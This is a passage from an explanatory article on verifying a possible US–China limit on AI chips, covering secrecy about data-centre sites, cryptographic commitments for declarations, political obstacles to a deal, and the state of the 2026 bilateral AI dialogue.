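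States also have honest reasons to withhold a full list. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that even basic information such as location or compute capacity could reveal other strategic secrets. A list of the largest sites would help an enemy choose targets for missiles or cyberattacks. Scher and colleagues see this vulnerability partly as an advantage, because data centres that are few and easy to find are easier to disable if a state breaks the deal, but a government might understandably refuse to hand over the list for the same reason.

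A state might also have reasons to keep its chip count secret. If it has far fewer chips than its rivals assume, it might not want to reveal that weakness, especially if it thinks their overestimate deters them. A state with more chips than assumed might fear that disclosure would bring tighter export controls.

There is some precedent for sharing such information. Scher and colleagues describe how, under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement. However, each side's satellites had already found most of the other's missile silos, so the exchange revealed less than a country would reveal by listing all its small data centres.

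Harack and colleagues discuss a cryptographic tool that could help, the digital commitment. It works like a sealed envelope. The owner cannot change the contents later, and nobody else can read them until the owner opens it. A state could seal a separate entry for each site on the day the deal began. When inspectors chose an entry at random, the state would open only that one. If a satellite found a data centre that looked undeclared, the state would have to open an entry showing that the site had been on the list from the start. The rival would learn about the sites gradually, and the state could not add a site to the list after it was found.

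Harack and colleagues point out that the inspecting state wants information quickly, to limit how long cheating could continue, while the inspected state may prefer to wait until the information is less sensitive. If the chips could finish a banned run in two months, information that arrived a year late would be almost useless.

### Is the count the hardest part?

Friedman thinks plans like the AI Futures Project's concentrate on the wrong problem. The United States and China might both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who inspects military sites and who gains once development slows. Better inspections cannot win over a country that finds the terms unacceptable. China might understand the risks but prefer weaker AI under its own control to stronger AI under foreign inspection.

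He also stresses that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have bargaining power because they make the chips or the equipment used to produce them. In the United States, private companies own the data centres, Congress controls government spending, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. A president could promise access to a data centre and then lose in court.

Friedman argues that any verification would require trust, since each side would have to rely on the other's initial declaration, on the inspectors and on the rules for judging evidence. He slightly overstates this, because each side can check the other's declaration against sales records, satellite images and physical counts instead of trusting it. But he is right that somebody must still judge what a discrepancy means.

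Friedman's main argument seems correct, but the count still matters. A government that knows only that its rival has between 1.5 and 2.8 million H100e will reject some terms that it would accept if the range were 1.9 to 2.1 million. A better count makes more deals possible, though it cannot make either side want one. Friedman recommends starting with narrow, reversible steps, such as notifying each other of certain activities and allowing limited access to declared civilian clusters. Those steps would also produce some of the evidence needed for a later cap.

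### Where the US–China talks stand

So far the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit it. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls it the "AI Dialogue".

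*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. His description of the dialogue's aims did not include counting or limiting chips.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and remained divided over AI chips and export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told other leaders the same day that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should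 always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That promise would be very hard to verify, and counting chips would not help. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

A cap on chips therefore looks distant. Officials could still use the incident channel later to ask about a missing shipment or an unexplained data centre before making a public accusation. The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, nine years before the two countries first limited their missiles. A similar wait for a chip cap would do more harm, because the untracked stock would keep growing.
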